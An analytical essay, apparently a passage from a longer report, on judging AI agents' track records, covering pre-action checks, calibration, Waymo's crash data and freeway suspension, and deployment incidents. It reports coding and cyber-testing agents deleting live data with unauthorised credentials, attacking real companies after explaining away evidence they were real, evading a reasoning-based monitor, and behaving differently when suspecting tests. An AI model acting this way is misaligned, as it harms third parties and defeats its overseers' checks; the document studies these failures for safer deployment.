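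A user's false claim can make agents more or less likely to act wrongly. In one test, users asked an agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, though its record showed one item inside. Among agents that reliably deleted folders that really were empty, the false claim cut deletions from 67% to 28%, because it gave them something to check. But when the user said there was only one reservation and the count showed two, cancellations rose from 65% to 78%. The earlier agents seem to have checked claims about the record they were about to change, but trusted claims about other records.

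### Checks before an action

An operator can also put a check between the agent and the action. Zhao and colleagues tried this on a benchmark of customer-service conversations, after adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the original search tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

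The researchers then changed the tool so that it released an account only after the user had given a matching street address. Wrong changes fell to zero, as the design guarantees for an honest user who knows the address. The agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when no second customer existed. The check barely hindered the agents because it interrupted them only when two customers matched, and it required the detail that told those customers apart.

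A general one-line warning in the prompt, which told agents to do only what the user's words authorised, was much less precise. It reduced cancellations from 54% to 9% when the count was two, but for most agents it also reduced them by more than 20 percentage points when there was only one reservation and cancelling was correct.

False alarms matter even more when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a checker catches 95% of harmful commands, wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones, and one command in 1,000 is harmful. For every 1,000 commands, it will raise about 51 alarms, about 50 of them false. A person who has to review every alarm may start approving commands without reading them. Restricting the checker to commands that can delete or overwrite records would help, because it would examine fewer harmless ones.

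Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FROM EVIDENCE TO ACTION*, studied whether agents do this kind of checking for themselves. Before refunding a supposed duplicate charge, for example, an agent should establish that the charge is a duplicate and that the customer is entitled to a refund. An agent that correctly grants or refuses a refund still fails the test if it did not investigate first. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two kinds of surrounding software.

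| Task | Success rates across the ten combinations |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a proposed action should go ahead | 78–98% |
| Investigate, then correctly do nothing | 34–73% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 31–61% |
| Take several actions, each depending on the last | 12–65% |

Agents often stopped investigating too soon or acted before they had the evidence. Once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly. Some agents took the right action without checking, so the low scores don't mean that agents did harm in half of the cases. An agent that skips the check will be right whenever the usual assumption holds, so its track record will look good until the assumption first fails.

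The gap between the first row and the others also affects how a company should test its agent. One model, GLM-5.2, judged 98% of the proposed actions correctly with one kind of software, but completed only 12% of the tasks that involved a chain of actions. An agent might likewise answer correctly whether B is safe for live batches, but still run B at night without checking the file size.

### An agent's estimate of its own chances

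A designer might prefer the agent to stop whenever it thinks it will probably fail. This requires the agent to know how likely it is to succeed. In an earlier study of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions, Plaut and two colleagues examined the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Models trained for conversation were poorly calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated. But answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this correlation was stronger in more capable models.

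The two properties are useful for different decisions. An agent that can rank its answers from most to least doubtful can choose which ten to ask the administrator about. To decide whether to act when a failure loses k times what a success gains, it needs the actual probability of failure, to compare with the earlier limit of 1/(k + 1), which is 4.8% when k is 20. With k at 20, an agent that is 99% confident but right only 90% of the time would act, and would lose an average of 1.1 times the gain from a success on each run.

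The operators could correct such overconfidence using a log of the agent's past predictions and their outcomes. But a correction learned on small test files may be wrong for live ones, so this log can be unrepresentative too. Multiple-choice questions are also much simpler than a task with many steps, where an early mistake can lower the chance of success without the agent noticing.

### From small stakes to large ones

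Designers can train an agent to ask at better moments. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes training a model by rewarding each useful question it asked a person. After practising on 120 tasks, the model asked fewer unnecessary questions and missed fewer necessary ones on new tasks. Training only on database queries also improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa. The model had apparently learned a general ability to tell when it lacked information.

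An agent trained on small losses may also act wrongly when losses are large. Suppose it trains on tasks where a failure loses ten times what a success gains. It could do well by learning to act whenever it is at least 91% sure. Where a failure loses 1,000 times what a success gains, it needs to be 99.9% sure, and acting at 91% loses an average of about 89 times the gain from a success. In training, this fixed rule would have produced the same behavior as one that adjusts to the stakes. Researchers cannot safely use real disasters to teach the difference, so they have to rely on simulated or described ones.

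Liu and colleagues found that when models should have abstained, they were hardly more likely to do so if the task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than if it only asked for a report. They refused 63% of the first group of tasks and 62% of the second. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

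Being able to undo actions can also change agents' behaviour in an unhelpful way. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for undoing their actions, and agents that had previously held back acted more often. That is reasonable if somebody corrects the mistakes, but the tool protects users only if they learn that there may be something to undo. Of the 12 agents that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases.

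### Needless stopping and the limits of simulated tools

How much needless stopping a company should accept depends on how often stopping is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same combined score in the paired tasks, but Gemini was better at acting and Opus at abstaining. Suppose a completed task gains 1, a needless stop gains nothing, and each failure to abstain loses k. Opus is then the better choice when k is above about 9 if the agent should abstain on one task in ten, or above about 100 if it should abstain on one in a hundred.

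This calculation overstates the harm, because in some of the failures to abstain the agent stopped without saying so and did no damage. Abstaining is also the right choice in half of the benchmark's tasks, whereas in an ordinary job the share is probably much smaller and often unknown. A company therefore cannot tell which model to use from a single score that covers both acting and abstaining.

Simulated tools are good for finding causes. Zhao and colleagues assigned the search results and changed nothing else, so they could be confident that listing the second reservation made the agents stop. Nobody could run that experiment on real customers' bookings. But the researchers also chose how often two customers would share a name, so the fact that agents made wrong changes in a quarter of conversations is little evidence of how often this happens in a real shop. A simulated tool also fails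 only in ways its designers thought of. If they did not know that B loads whole files into memory, their simulated B would handle a live batch perfectly, and an agent that ran it without hesitation would get full marks.

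## What deployed systems have shown

Deployed systems meet conditions that no researcher arranged, such as a closed road, or a live database that an agent mistakes for a test copy. Their records come from real use, but often nobody has counted how many chances there were for something to go wrong.

### Safe streets and closed freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five cities with nobody at the wheel. They had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58.

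On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the same cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that the DMV also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. The DMV said the cars' repeated driving into construction zones was an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere but kept its cars running on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas.

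The good record and the suspension are compatible because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Waymo's comparison also counts only crashes, so it omits near misses, such as a car that drives into a closure and endangers the people working there without hitting anything.

Including freeways might not have changed the overall injury crash rate much. If 2% of the miles had been on freeways, and the cars had injury crashes there ten times as often as elsewhere, the rate would have risen from 0.67 to 0.79 per million miles, which is still 79% below the present human benchmark.

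Miles are also the wrong unit for judging how the cars handle closures. If a car came to a freeway closure once every 100,000 miles, a million freeway miles would include only ten closures. Even if the cars handled all ten correctly, the upper limit on the chance of driving into the next one would be 26%. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken corrective steps, but its cars kept driving into closures. A few months without incidents after a repair are weak evidence that it worked if the cars rarely encountered the problem during that time.

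The average hides large differences between cities too:

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their reduction in crashes relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco, because human drivers crash more than three times as often there as in Phoenix. The overall reduction would therefore change if Waymo's mix of cities changed, even if its cars drove as before.

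The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, so further practice at intersections could barely reduce the total.

Waymo acknowledges several other gaps. It pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would make each part less informative. It cannot adjust the comparison for time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. It has too few miles to judge deaths separately, as expected from Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Its cars can also ask a remote human for information in unusual situations, so the record would be a poor guide to how the same cars would perform without that help.

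An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The institute also counted less serious crashes, and its data stop before most of Waymo's miles, so its findings don't contradict the 84% reduction in the table. The difference shows that a city's result can depend on which crashes an analyst counts and over what period.

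The street record is still strong evidence about ordinary driving in these cities, because a reduction of 82% over so many miles is far too large to be luck. Stopping freeway rides while continuing street rides treats the two records separately, in line with Salako and Muhammad's operational slices.

### A deletion meant for a test copy

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, gives the most direct account of the damage in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

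The agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, a kind of password for programs, which it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds.

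When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not read the hosting company's documentation or checked whether the live system used the same volume. Its instructions also told it never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

An explanation a model writes afterwards may not describe what led to the action. But the main point holds without the explanation, because the agent deleted a live volume while working on a test system, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

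Crane had made a wrong assumption as well. He had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. According to the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), deletions made through its website could be undone for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes at once, with no way to undo it. Even a record of fifty harmless deletions through the website would have been unrepresentative of deletions through the programming interface.

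The first reports overstated the permanent loss. Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate copies off site for disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

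The data were therefore recoverable, but rental firms had already spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they could not see. The recovery also does not justify the agent's decision, because the agent had no evidence that anyone could reverse the deletion. An operator who logged the case as "no data lost" would make the action look safer than it was.

Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Crane argues that limits like this must be built into the systems an agent uses, because written instructions are only advisory. The delay helps regardless of why an agent made a mistake, as long as somebody notices within two days.

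A second case of deleted data came from a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed it in July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and examined it more closely in September. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet, where it found a real company with the same name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

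In this case the agent knew that the company was real. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it, and it almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Both agents treated being able to reach something as permission to act on it. Asking a person first would probably have prevented either deletion.

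### Real systems taken for simulated ones

The September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four incidents, including the one with Opus 4.7. In each, Anthropic's prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access. The models gained access to real organisations' systems, and some discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task, and that they were also reckless.

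Two experiments support the new reading. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its incident, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic also edited the evidence and re-ran the model from the middle of the task. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

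Discounting evidence can greatly change which actions seem worthwhile. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and an action would do k times as much harm on a real system as it would do good in a simulated one. Acting is worthwhile only if k is below 99. Now the model sees something twenty times as likely on a real system as on a simulated one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the system is real rises from 1% to about 17%, and the limit on k falls to about 5. A model that explains the evidence away will still act when k is between 5 and 99.

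But a better estimate is not enough if the model gives too little weight to the harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, investigated a separate incident with Mythos 5 in its own tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that real people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

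The outcome of a single run can also depend on luck. One of Anthropic's internal models tested whether its surroundings were real, drew the wrong conclusion, and later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in that incident, it usually didn't stop. A log of only the original run would make the model look more careful than it was.

Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the system as simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of its surroundings can repeat the agent's mistake.

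### Records earned under test

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this serious. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has since added such exercises. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

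It isn't clear what these rates predict about real use. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from this, and calls the design of representative tests an open research problem.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it and still behave as usual. If the suspicion doesn't change how the model behaves, its test record carries over to real use, at least in this respect.

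Suppose a model completes 1,000 tests without a harmful action, but in 960 of them it suspects it is being tested. If that suspicion changes its behavior, only the other 40 tests may show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

| Clean cases | Number | Upper limit on the rate of harmful actions (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Tests the model did not suspect | 40 | 7.2% |

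Only the second row is directly relevant to use in which the model suspects nothing. Its 40 cases may still be a poor sample, because they could be the simplest tests or the ones least concerned with safety. Another 1,000 tests of the same kind would add about 40 more cases.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain, because a model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use. People usually worry that it will behave better, but in the simulation incidents, models that described their surroundings as simulated used this to justify harmful actions. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which is sensible because a model can also call a real system simulated.

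Researchers could settle some of this by measuring how suspicion of a test affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity to examine its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This figure is closer to what an operator needs than the 96%, because it concerns choices and not only thoughts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model safer or less safe.

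The company could give the night agent the same task with and without signs that it is a test. It might label half of its invented customer records as test data, give the others realistic names, and compare how often the agent checks the file size. A large difference would mean that the agent's clean test record is weak evidence of how it behaves on live nights.

### How users relax

Using an agent builds a different kind of track record, and users often decide for themselves when it is long enough to rely on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval for all actions.

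| Experience | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 sessions | Automatic approval of all actions | About 20% of sessions |
| 750 sessions | Automatic approval of all actions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Around 10 sessions | Interrupting the agent | 5% of turns |
| More experienced users | Interrupting the agent | About 9% of turns |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets the two changes together as users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, but an interruption only helps if the user can react before the harm is done, and deleting PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

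The comparison doesn't follow typical users over time. It includes only people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, and people who lost work early and gave up the tool never reached 750 sessions. Some of the rise may also come from users learning where the setting is.

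The growing trust had some basis. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It is unclear whether these successes are evidence about the actions that matter most.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by many companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Suppose this share also held in Claude Code, and that a user's 750 sessions each contained ten actions. If all 7,500 actions went well, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be 0.04%. But only 60 of them would have been irreversible, so the upper limit for that group would be 4.9%. The user would have good reason to let ordinary edits run without approval but much less reason to do the same for deletions, and full automatic approval would allow both.

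In the same sample, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic notes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

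Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, running to April 2026. By then users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool, enough to build a long record of ordinary successes within a few months. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, however, so it is better suited to comparing users than to showing how one person's caution changes.

Utah's prescription pilot fixed in advance how many cases physicians must review before oversight is reduced. People who use coding agents decide for themselves when to reduce oversight, usually without working out what the agent's record supports. A company could let its agent earn automatic approval separately for each class of action, so that even after thousands of successful edits it would still need approval to delete anything.

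### Incidents without a denominator

An incident shows that a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires a count of similar actions that went well. PocketOS is a single case, and nobody knows how many times coding agents have deleted a staging volume correctly, so the failure rate could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

Public collections of incidents depend heavily on what becomes news. Crane posted publicly about his loss and reporters picked it up, while a user who lost a folder of notes might tell nobody. Entries can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss, while the AI Incident Database adds that Railway helped to recover data. Someone who used only the OECD entry would overestimate the harm, and someone who counted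 the two entries as separate cases would also overestimate the frequency.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's own logs are therefore less likely to contain many similar undiscovered cases, though the search relied partly on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first pass had flagged.

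The four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts, but that ratio is not a useful failure rate, because in most of the transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to reach a real system. A better denominator would be the far smaller number of runs in which a model had a difficult task, an open connection and false information about its surroundings.

The total number of runs is clearer for the AISI incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% range about 10% to 36%). That rate is alarming, but it comes from a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and the usual safeguards switched off, so it would greatly overstate the risk in ordinary office work.

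Most of the figures above come from companies reporting on their own products, and those companies chose what to measure. Outsiders can check some more easily than others. Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that a federal regulator requires, and it offers the data for download, so other researchers can repeat the analysis or choose a different benchmark. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude itself judged whether actions were risky or irreversible, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff.

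The company that runs the night agent can at least keep its own count of the nights on which the agent could have deleted or overwritten something. Its log should include the nights when the agent asked first or did nothing. If the company logs only completed transfers and losses, nobody will be able to tell whether a year without a loss came from good judgement or from never facing a difficult file.
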